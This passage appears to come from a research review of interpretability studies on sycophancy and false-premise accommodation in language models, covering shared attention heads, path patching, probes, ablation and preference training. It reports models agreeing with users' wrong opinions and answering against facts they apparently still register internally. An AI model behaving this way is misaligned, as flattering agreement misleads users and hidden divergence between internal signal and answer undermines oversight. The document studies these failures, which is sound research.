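Pandey tested twelve open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions that each came with a right and a wrong answer. The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" The false-statement prompts turned a question and an answer into a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Each task had 200 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in whether the answer was right. No question appeared in both tasks, so a head that responds to one particular fact was unlikely to stand out in both.

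For each task, Pandey computed a difference-of-means direction at the last token of the prompt. The sycophancy direction is the average for wrong opinions minus the average for correct ones, so despite its name, it does not compare responses that agree with responses that object. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, therefore suspect that the heads Pandey found reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Both directions separate false claims from true ones, so an overlap between the tasks shows that the same heads respond to falsehood in both settings, but showing that they affect agreement requires an intervention.

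To rank the heads, Pandey measured how much each one's contribution to the residual stream changes when the claim is false:

score = |W(v_false − v_true)|

Here v is the head's average output on each kind of prompt, and W is the matrix that converts this output into a residual-stream vector. The score is the length of the change in that vector between kinds of prompt. The top heads for each task were the √N highest-scoring of a model's N heads, rounded up. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15. Two random lists of that length would share about one head (15²/208 ≈ 1.1), but the lists for the two tasks shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

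A head that writes long vectors on every prompt could top both lists without responding to errors in particular. Pandey therefore replaced the false-statement task with other question-answering tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when the new task still involved judging correctness and fell to five when it did not. Those five are probably heads that many tasks use. A finer comparison in Llama-3.1-8B used features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from the activations. Of the 100 strongest features for sycophancy, 41 were also among the strongest for false statements, but 24 were among the strongest for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The shared components seem to handle evaluation in general, with some emphasis on factual errors.

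The ranking is also only a proxy for influence on the answer. In three smaller models, Pandey measured influence directly with activation patching, which replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another. The two tasks shared ten of their 15 most influential heads in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only three in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance among that Llama model's 1,024 heads, but it is a much weaker overlap than the 21 of 32 that the ranking by length gave for the same model.

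### Tracing the paths between heads

Two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently. Activation patching does not isolate a connection, because changing one head affects everything after it, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used to trace a small model's handling of names, restricts the change to one route. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) sets it out as four runs of the model. For a pair of sycophancy prompts, they would be:

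1. Run the model on the prompt in which the user is right and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the prompt in which the user is wrong and save those outputs too.
3. Run the second prompt again, setting one head (the sender) to its output from the first run and holding the other heads at their outputs from the second. Record what now arrives at the receiver, which is either a later head or the model's final output.
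4. Run the second prompt once more with only the receiver changed to match the recording. Any change in the answer is due to the direct path from sender to receiver.

The effect of a path is the share of the difference between the two prompts that it restores:

restoration = (L_patched − L_wrong) / (L_right − L_wrong)

L is the logit for agreeing minus the logit for disagreeing. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token.

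In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey compared 275 connections and found that their effects in the sycophancy task correlated almost perfectly with their effects in the false-statement task (r = 0.993). In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the correlations among these two tasks and a third, instructed lying, were 0.988 to 0.995. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood. A few very strong connections can produce a high correlation by themselves, but only if the same connections are strongest in each task.

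The evidence is weaker for the largest models, where Pandey traced only the direct paths from heads to the final output. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average path from a shared head restored 2,248 times as much as the average path from any other head in the sycophancy task. But most of the other heads restored almost nothing, so the ratio would be very large even if the shared heads did little. Patching the whole shared set at once restored about 13% of the difference, so much of the influence on that model's answer must come from elsewhere.

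### Silencing the shared heads

With the output of its 13 shared heads set to zero, Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

If silencing the heads makes the model agree more, the heads normally restrain agreement. Removing the signal then changes the response, so the signal is causally linked to behaviour and fails the test of independent change. Gemma-2-2B seems to have a working restraint that is sometimes too weak, rather than a strict routing failure. Its factual accuracy, however, can stay the same while both the signal and the agreement rate change.

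Accuracy may be a poor measure of what the model still recognises, though. The test has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. Pandey also cites Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was 50% before and after silencing, but a score already at chance can't show a loss of recognition. Qwen2.5-32B is more informative because it started above chance, at 68.5%, and fell to 67.5% after silencing.

Accuracy can stay steady and above chance even when a model's answers change a lot. Suppose a model judges 100 true and 100 false statements and gets 80 of the true ones and 58 of the false ones right, or 69% overall. If silencing some heads made it answer "true" more often, it might get 98 and 42 right, or 70% overall, while accepting 58 of the false statements instead of 42. The sycophancy rate has a similar weakness because it counts only agreement with wrong opinions. A model that had begun to agree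 with everyone would score as more sycophantic, whether or not it had lost a signal about errors.

Some evidence suggests such a shift. Pandey multiplied the shared direction by the model's output weights to see which words it promotes. In Gemma, the end associated with errors promotes words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the opposite end promotes "yup", "agreed" and "yes". The heads may therefore be writing the answer itself, or something close to it, after other components have recognised the error. Knowing how often the silenced model agrees with correct opinions, and how accurate it is on true and false statements separately, would help settle this.

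Pandey checked that silencing other strong heads would not have the same effect. The table shows how far silencing the shared heads moved L, compared with silencing random heads with equally large output weights. A positive number is a shift towards agreement.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Matched random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
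| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In most of these models, the shared heads restrain agreement more than comparable heads do, but the difference is small in Mistral-7B, and in Qwen3-8B the effect is reversed. According to an appendix, silencing Qwen3-8B's shared heads lowered its agreement with wrong opinions by 61 percentage points, so those heads evidently promote agreement. Researchers therefore can't infer from a head's response to errors whether it will promote or restrain agreement.

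A further experiment complicates the idea that the shared heads act as a brake on agreement, even in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey ablated all of the model's attention heads and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two was enough to bring agreement with wrong opinions back to its usual level of 32%. The shared heads therefore have no fixed effect, since they raised agreement when the other heads were missing and lowered it when the others were present. The result with the other heads present is more relevant, because a model with almost no working attention can hardly compare a user's answer with the facts.

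### Whether the models agree despite the signal

The paper's title makes the stronger claim that models register the error even when they agree with it. Gemma-2-2B agreed with 28% of the wrong opinions, so its average activations for wrong opinions mostly reflect cases where it did not agree. The signal could be weak or missing in the cases where it did.

Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, and presumably with the correct ones too. Pandey trained a probe on its activations to distinguish wrong opinions from correct ones, and the probe also separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. This nearly holds behaviour fixed, although the probe could still be detecting how close the model was to disagreeing.

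Pandey also looked for signs that models first favour the correct answer and then override it. Pandey used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to a middle layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer, Pandey subtracted the average score for trials that ended in agreement from the average for trials that ended in disagreement. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at layer 19 of 26 and had fallen by more than half by the end, which Pandey takes as a sign of late override. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was widest at the final layer.

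The peak in Gemma-2-2B is weak evidence for an override. If the model had first tended towards correcting the user in both groups and then moved away from correction in one, the groups would be similar in the middle layers and separate later. Instead, the gap between them is widest before the last layer, which suggests that they already differed by that point.

### Opinions without a right answer

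To test whether the heads respond to falsehood or to agreement in general, Pandey used contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." The direction for this task contrasts agreeing with such claims and disagreeing with them. In each of five models, some heads ranked among the top for all three of the sycophancy, false-statement and opinion tasks. Gemma-2-2B had four such heads, about 51 times the number expected by chance.

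However, the heads write in different directions for opinions and for facts. The absolute cosine between the two directions was below 0.14 in every model tested, whereas what the leading heads write for sycophancy and for false statements had average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks also had little effect on agreement with opinions, lowering the rate by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B and raising it slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

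A head can be shared in this way because its score measures the length of a change and ignores its direction. Suppose a false claim changes a head's output by (3, 0) and a contested opinion changes it by (0, 3). Both changes have length 3, so the head gets the same score on both tasks, but the changes are perpendicular, with a cosine of zero. Later layers can respond to one change and not the other, so a single head can take part in two separate processes.

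Pandey argues that the right angle between the factual and opinion directions shows the heads do not carry one general-purpose signal. It is weaker evidence against the factual direction being simply a tendency to say no. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B agreed with at least 93% of the opinions, so their responses hardly varied in that task, and a tendency to say no would have contributed little to the opinion direction.

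The result may not extend to other models or other ways of constructing the direction. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared conversations in which a model gave in to pushback with ones in which it held its position. Their directions for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding either direction changed both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma, whereas in Llama each direction had a much larger effect on its own kind. They took activations from the end of the response, after the model had either given in or held its position, so their directions may partly encode the act of giving in.

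### Training that changes agreement

Training can also help separate the signal from behaviour, because developers sometimes change how often a model agrees with users without trying to change what it recognises. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different later training. The older model agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time, and the newer one 3.5%. Sycophancy and false statements shared 57 of their 72 leading heads in the older model and still shared 51 in the newer one.

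Ablating the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one, which started much lower and had more room to rise. Pandey infers that the training masked the mechanism without removing it. But the ablated newer model would agree with about 30% of wrong opinions, still less than the older model does without ablation, so the training must also have changed something this direction doesn't control.

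Zephyr-7B was trained from Mistral-7B using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Sycophancy instead became 3.6 times as common, but the correlation between the two tasks' head rankings barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848. Later training does not seem to create the overlap either, since Pandey found it in an untuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

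Pandey also used DPO to make two models less sycophantic. The training set had 1,000 pairs of responses, half to users with wrong opinions and half to users with correct ones, so a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's starting rate was 28% in the silencing experiment, so rates from different experiments are not comparable. The AUROC of a sycophancy probe on false statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled changed the AUROC by 0.002 or less.

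These results suggest that agreement in Gemma-2-2B depends on the signal, but not the reverse. Removing the heads that carry the signal changes the model's agreement, while training can change how often the model agrees and leave the signal much the same. But the probe test measures how closely a model's internal representations of sycophancy and false statements still resemble each other, so it does not establish that a monitor built before training would still work afterwards.

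### Shared heads and separate directions

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, then challenged the answers with phrases such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" For every attention head, they trained a probe to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept one.

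In Gemma-3-4B, these probes shared only 32% of their top 32 heads with earlier work's probes for truthful answers, and the two sets of directions had a mean cosine of −0.22. Steering the model along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but didn't change the share of correct answers that it abandoned. Steering the most relevant heads away from the sycophancy direction cut that share from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Random directions also lowered Llama's share, to 42.7%, so not all of its improvement is due to the sycophancy direction.

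Genadi and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms, but the two overlap more than chance would predict. The two lists of 32 heads shared about ten, whereas two random lists of that size would share about four of Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads. One would also expect a negative cosine if giving in were partly the opposite of being truthful.

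Much of the disagreement with Pandey arises because the two studies' directions contrast different things. Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones, whereas Genadi and colleagues compared giving in with holding firm. A head can encode that the user is wrong without encoding whether the model will give in. The same head can also contribute to both processes by writing a different direction for each, as in the pineapple example. Shared heads are therefore compatible with distinct directions, and neither study refutes the other.

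A similar difference probably explains why two studies of probes disagree. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for true and false statements were little better than chance at detecting when Llama-3.3-70B had changed its answer to suit the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Pandey's sycophancy probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey suggests that ordinary probes learn details specific to one task, while a difference of means isolates what the tasks share. But an appendix describes the probes that produced the higher scores as ordinary ones trained on the full residual stream. The labels are a more likely explanation, because Ying and colleagues tested for a change in the model's answer, while Pandey tested for an error in the claim.

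Ying and colleagues could still train one probe that worked on every kind of truth and lying they tested, including sycophantic lying. A common direction therefore exists, even though probes trained on a single task miss it. But steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The common direction may represent information that the model does not use when it answers.

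### The heads that carry the user's opinion

A full account of agreement also has to include whatever pushes the model towards the user's answer. Chen and colleagues looked for this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions that the models answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong option. For comparison, they swapped the letters of the options, which changes the letter the model should give without any pressure from a user's opinion.

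In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last token at around layer 12, but the model retrieved its answer only after layer 16. The early effect came from a few heads that encode the option the user endorsed but not the correct option. Silencing these heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. In the other two models, the same signal was spread over more heads.

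Removing these heads makes a model agree less, the reverse of what happened when Pandey silenced heads in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement may therefore depend on a balance between heads that carry the user's opinion and heads that register the error. If so, the components that recognise the error would be only some of those that govern agreement.

Chen and colleagues also found little sign that the model first reaches a correct answer and then overrides it. When the user endorsed a wrong option, the logit lens showed all four options near chance until layer 16, after which the user's option rose sharply. The user's opinion seems to steer the model before it has settled on an answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a compatible mechanism, in which a few late attention heads copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion changes which option that is. However, the logit lens only detects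 information in a form close to the model's output, so the models may have represented the error in a form it misses.

Which heads matter also depends on the kind of pressure. The ten most important early heads were largely the same whether the user named a letter, described the answer or proposed a different one in a second turn, with eight in common each time. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same, and some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Genadi and colleagues studied this bare pushback and Pandey studied stated opinions, which is another reason to expect their leading heads to differ.

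### When the falsehood is a premise

All of these users state their view openly or challenge an answer. A user who writes "I believe Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. Am I correct?" is asking whether the claim is true, while one who writes "When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" treats the claim as background and asks for a date.

"Am I correct?" and "true or false?" both ask for a verdict on the claim. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the overlap between heads disappeared when the comparison task no longer required a verdict. The shared heads may belong to a process that checks claims on request, and a question about a date, which doesn't ask for a verdict, might never trigger it.

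The form of the answer also changes. A direction that favours "none" over "yes" can determine the reply to "Am I correct?" almost by itself. A reply to the Einstein question doesn't have to begin with yes or no, whether it accommodates the false premise or corrects it, so silencing the shared heads might leave accommodation unchanged even if those heads did carry a false-premise signal.

A false premise also involves less social pressure. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, especially in the first person, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy rises further when the user expresses conviction. Someone who asks when Einstein won the prize has proposed no date, so the opinion heads have no rival answer to carry. But Sieker and colleagues cite research in which presuppositions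 often persuaded people more than direct assertions did. A model may accommodate a premise because nothing prompted it to check, rather than out of deference to the user.

Experiments could separate these explanations by presenting the same falsehood both as a stated opinion and as the premise of a question. If silencing the shared heads made models accommodate more false premises as well as agree with more false opinions, the case for shared components would extend to false premises. If a probe detected the error in the stated opinion but not in the question about the date, the model may never have evaluated the premise.

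## The case that there is no stable recognition to separate

Both accounts so far assume that a model represents the error when it accommodates a false premise. But the premise may disrupt the model's recall of the contradicting fact, leaving no clear recognition of the error. Or the probes that appear to detect a false-premise signal may be detecting something else, such as the wording of the prompt or how strongly the model favours one answer.

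### Interference with recall

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, make the most detailed case for interference. They asked Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b, two chat models from Meta, about the release years of films and the prizes people had won. They kept only the facts that each model got right, so accuracy on these direct questions was 100%. They then swapped the true year for a wrong one in questions such as "Who are the main characters in the [wrong year] film [title]?" Llama-2-13b scored 24.3% on the 4,004 matching false-premise questions about films and 4.8% on those about prizes.

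An answer counted as correct if it contained the true year, so a reply that rejected the false year without giving the true one would count as a failure. The score therefore probably understates how often the models corrected the premise. Phrasing also had large effects that the average doesn't show. When asked what a film was about, Llama-2-13b gave the true year in 42% of its answers if the wrong year came after the title, but in only 2% if it came before. Llama-2-7b scored between 41 and 42% with either order. The gap in Llama-2-13b may arise because these models process text from left to right, so they read an early year before they have a title to compare it with, but this is equally true of Llama-2-7b.

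To locate the disturbance, Yuan and colleagues followed each question with a fill-in-the-blank sentence that asks for the true fact. For each layer, they computed

S = |Σ A ⊙ ∂L/∂A|

Here A is a head's attention pattern (how much each token draws on the others), L is the model's loss on the blank, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the sum runs over the heads in the layer. A high score means attention to a token matters for filling the blank. In the early layers, the models focused mainly on the wrong year, and more so on questions they got wrong. In the middle layers, the emphasis moved to the film or person. Yuan and colleagues interpret this shift as resistance to the disturbance. The shift was also larger on questions the models got wrong.

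Yuan and colleagues then used patching to find the attention heads responsible. They ran the model with "XX" in place of the wrong year, then returned to the original question and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the "XX" run, keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. They measured each head's influence by the resulting change in the answer's score. In Llama-2-7b, a few heads stood out, mostly in the first half of the network, and they called these false premise heads. The two whose attention they examined attended mostly to neighbouring tokens, so they would do little to connect a year to a film.

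Setting the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the wrong year made the true year appear in many more answers.

| Model and questions | Heads silenced | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7b, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama-2-13b, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-13b, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

The silenced heads are about 1% or less of each model's total, and silencing random heads instead left the film scores almost unchanged. In Llama-2-7b, heads chosen using the prize questions worked about as well on the film questions. In Llama-2-13b, silencing such heads gave scores from 38 to 63%, depending on which question template was used to choose them.

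Yuan and colleagues also report that the models were more uncertain when they failed, with an AUROC above 0.9 in Llama-2-13b. However, their best uncertainty score treats correct and incorrect sampled answers differently, so it partly measures what it is supposed to predict.

The silencing results are stronger evidence, but they do not show that the model still recognised the error with the heads silenced. Silencing a head at the tokens of the wrong year may only make the year harder to read. A model that can't read the year would answer from memory and might mention the true one without noticing the mistake in the question. Every question in the test had a false premise, so the results don't show whether silencing the same heads would also make a correct year harder to read.

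### Copying what the prompt says

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the finding of false premise heads, but *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rechecked three earlier studies of a similar conflict. In these tests, the prompt states a falsehood and the model must finish a sentence: "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2, a small early model, gave the true answer to only 4% of 10,000 such prompts, although it had answered all of them correctly without the falsehood. Multiplying two late heads' attention to the false word by ten raised this to 53%.

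These heads suppress copying from the prompt whether the prompt is right or wrong, rather than detecting falsehoods. When Campregher and colleagues put the true fact in the prompt instead of a false one, the same change brought the share of true answers below 70%. The heads' influence also depends on the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, one head favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. A model can therefore appear to resist a falsehood without any component having detected one. The false premise heads may do the opposite and help the model take in whatever year the question supplies.

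Attention seems to encourage this copying. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares attention-based Pythia models with Mamba models, which have no attention, while holding the training data fixed. After a 31-line text with a planted falsehood, the Pythia models repeated the falsehood on 93.5 to 100% of the items whose true answer they knew. The Mamba models kept their own answer on 20 to 68% of all the conflicting items, compared with at most 4.2% for Pythia. Following a supplied text can be right, though, so a high copying rate is not necessarily a failure of recognition.

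Evidence that early layers are the cause is weaker. In *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024), switching off attention in certain layers near the start or end of Gemma-7B made it more accurate on TruthfulQA, but no such change improved Mistral.

If the wrong year interferes with recall, the true year should be harder to read from the activations when the model accommodates the premise than when it corrects it, whereas if the failure lies in routing, the true year should be equally readable in both cases. Yuan and colleagues measured the influence of heads on a fill-in-the-blank answer, which is related evidence but doesn't settle which explanation is right.

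### Probes that detect the format of a task

The other version of this view concerns the probes, which can exploit any difference between two sets of prompts, including unintended ones. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 problems requiring deduction, induction or inference to the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset, with its own vocabulary and layout.

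Sahoo and colleagues used regression to estimate the part of each activation that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. When they subtracted this part, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%. They conclude that the probe had been detecting format.

This result was almost guaranteed, because each type of reasoning had its own dataset, so subtracting whatever the dataset predicts also subtracts whatever the type of reasoning predicts. If deductive problems average 10 along some direction and inductive ones average 2, subtracting each dataset's average centres both groups on zero, whether the gap came from layout or from a real difference in reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length to future work.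 Steering between types of reasoning did no better than random directions (p = 0.286), but with at most 15 problems, this test could easily have missed an effect.

The study therefore doesn't establish what the probe detected. It does show that perfect accuracy is weak evidence of what a probe detects when prompts with different labels come from different sources, such as a collection of trick questions and a collection of ordinary ones. The edited pairs in FalseQA and Du and Hu's matched prompts are less prone to this problem but not free of it, since even the directions that Du and Hu discarded as reflecting topic and format separated their prompts well.

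### Probes that detect how settled an answer is

Matching the wording would still leave the model's confidence as a possible explanation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that probes and steering vectors for correctness, safety or bias really track how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. They group together all the responses that give the same answer and call the total probability of the group that answer's mass, m. The concentration of the answers is

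C = Σ m²

which is the chance that two independent responses agree. Masses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give C = 0.66, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.34. In four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models, a linear probe could estimate concentration from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given two new questions, it picked the one with the more concentrated answers 63 to 78% of the time.

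A false premise could easily lower C. A model asked when Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity might divide its probability between 1921, 1922 and various corrections, whereas it might put nearly all of it on 1921 if asked about his prize for the photoelectric effect. A probe for low concentration would then separate the two questions without the model representing anything as false. Yu and colleagues did not test false premises, so this is an extension of their idea.

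They trained probes to distinguish correct completed answers from wrong ones, always labelling the correct answer as positive. Probes trained on questions where the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability did better on new questions than a baseline that ranked answers by their average log-probability. Probes trained on questions where the model assigned the wrong answer a higher probability did worse than the baseline. This held in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

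Another probe was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model gave a higher probability. It still chose the correct answer 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. Steering showed a similar dependence on probability. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favour correct answers favoured the wrong answer on questions where the model already gave that answer a higher probability.

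These experiments do not cleanly separate probability from recognition. When a model gives a wrong answer most of its probability, it may simply be mistaken, and a probe for what the model represents as true would then also point to the wrong answer. False premises could help distinguish probability from recognition, because a model may deny a claim when asked directly and still answer as if it were true. Du and Hu's difficulty check also counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. Hard answerable questions presumably have less concentrated answers than easy ones, but the recognition direction only weakly separated hard questions from easy ones.

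If probes detect only wording or concentration, the false-premise signal should disappear once researchers match true- and false-premise questions on both. The probes should also flag a sound question as faulty if its wording is unusual or its answer is very uncertain. Under both the routing and shared-components accounts, some signal should survive the matching.

### Truth probes and their context

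Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to text that shouldn't affect them. They used four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and put different sentences in front of a claim. For example, the statement that December is during the winter for New York supports the claim that New York has its shortest days in December. An unrelated sentence or a string of random characters does not. Where p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns to the claim, the error is

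error = |p(after irrelevant text) − p(alone)| / |p(after relevant text) − p(alone)|

In Llama-2-7b, probes trained on claims without context often had an error close to 1, which means random characters shifted their outputs about as much as real evidence did. Training on claims paired with relevant sentences roughly halved the error.

In its later layers, OLMo-7B depended more on whether an earlier sentence was affirmed or denied after instruction tuning than before. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. If the same happens with presuppositions, a chat model may represent a false premise as true by the time it answers, which would leave no error to recognise.

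The same study also offers some support for truth probes. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activations in Llama-2-13b towards "false", the probe's rating of claims that follow from the premise fell by at most about ten percentage points. The direction therefore affects how the model processes later sentences, even though irrelevant text can disturb it.

Whole conversations can have larger effects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using general yes-or-no questions. The probe's output reversed when the prompt announced that it was opposite day and gave examples of inverted answers, so the probe had evidently been tracking which answer the situation called for. They then trained a more robust probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day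 prompts.

This probe also reversed after a scripted conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. It then scored false answers about the conversation's subject as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions was still 95%. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request caused much smaller shifts, so playing a role seems to matter more than having false content in the prompt.

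The internal signal and the answers reversed together, whereas a routing failure would leave the signal intact while the answer went wrong. But the evidence comes from only a handful of conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after a "yes" or "no" had been supplied, so they could not show that the reversal caused the wrong answers. A single mistaken date also puts far less pressure on a model than a long role-play, so for one-off questions, the finding that the signal stayed stable for general science facts may be more relevant.

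### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

When a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, researchers often infer that the model contains information its answers don't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this inference in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models without chat training. On CREAK, a set of true and false statements, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and a linear probe on its activations was right 71.0% of the time.

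The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while GPT-J answered without any. After Liu, Casper and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became 4.0 points more accurate than the probe's on CREAK and 6.9 points more accurate on SciQ, a set of science questions. Some of what looked like hidden knowledge may therefore have come from the probe's training on the task.

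They also sorted the disagreements by confidence. In a routing failure, one would expect a probe that is confidently right and an answer that is confidently wrong. Only CREAK had many such cases, and it also had many errors by the probe. On SciQ and BoolQ, a set of questions from web searches, either the probe or the model was usually unsure, or each did better on different questions. Combining the two as

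p = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

with λ chosen on separate questions, raised accuracy for GPT-J on SciQ to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the model alone. The model's answers therefore drew on information that the probe had missed. Liu, Casper and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different pathways from the model's activations to a prediction, with no need to suppose that the model was withholding what it knew.

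If this explanation is right, a probe that flags an accommodated premise as false should often do so with low confidence, and it should miss some premises that the model corrects. Under the routing account, the probe should be confident in the cases that the model gets wrong. The evidence comes from two old models with one prompt format per experiment, so it can't settle the question for current systems. Liu, Casper and colleagues expected better prompts to change the results, especially on CREAK.

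### Interference alongside partial recognition

Defenders of the routing account can point out that silencing five heads, with no further training, made Llama-2-7b give the true year in many more answers. The fact had remained in the model, and the middle layers' shift towards the film or person suggests that some recall was under way even in failed answers. Defenders can also point out that Du and Hu's steering made models call ordinary questions impossible more often than steering along random directions did, which would be unlikely if the direction encoded only layout. A direction that encoded uncertainty might have the same effect, so this is stronger evidence against the format explanation than against Yu and colleagues' explanation.

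On the shared-components account, interference may be one of two opposing influences on whether a model agrees with the user. False premise heads resemble the opinion-carrying heads that Chen and colleagues found, since silencing either kind makes a model go along with the user less. One model could contain both these heads and heads that restrain agreement, like those Pandey found in Gemma-2-2B.

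*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) describes such a mixture in models that answer questions about images. Each question contains a false premise about the image, and the experiment patches in activations from a run without that premise, one head at a time. Some heads push the model towards the answer that the false premise implies, and others push against it. The second group may register the conflict between text and image, or may just counteract whatever is in the text, true or false, like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2. A test with true premises could distinguish these possibilities.

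A false premise can also weaken recall without erasing it. Suppose a model normally scores the true year 4 points above any other and corrects the user whenever that lead is at least 2. If a wrong year in the question cuts the lead to 1, the model accommodates the premise, but a probe could still detect the remaining lead. Detecting a signal when the model accommodates a premise therefore does not rule out interference, because the signal may be what remains of a stronger one. Researchers could estimate how much interference contributes by measuring the strength of the true answer at each layer, first with no year in the question and then with a wrong one.

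## Whether a signal remains once wording and output confidence are controlled

To check whether a probe for false premises detects only wording or the model's confidence, researchers measure how well wording alone and confidence alone distinguish questions with false premises from those without. If the probe does clearly better than both, the activations contain information beyond wording and confidence. The most relevant test, from July 2026, used questions that people had asked in earnest. It built on earlier work on a simpler fault, where the accompanying passage doesn't answer the question.

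### Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions about passages, many of which did not contain the answer. For one of the three datasets, they picked the paragraph closest in meaning to the question, so that a mismatch in topic would not reveal which questions were unanswerable.

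The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unanswerable" verdicts that are right (precision). With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 6 and 46 out of 100. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, they scored between 54 and 92. The models could therefore often detect that the answer was missing, but with the ordinary prompt they usually answered anyway.

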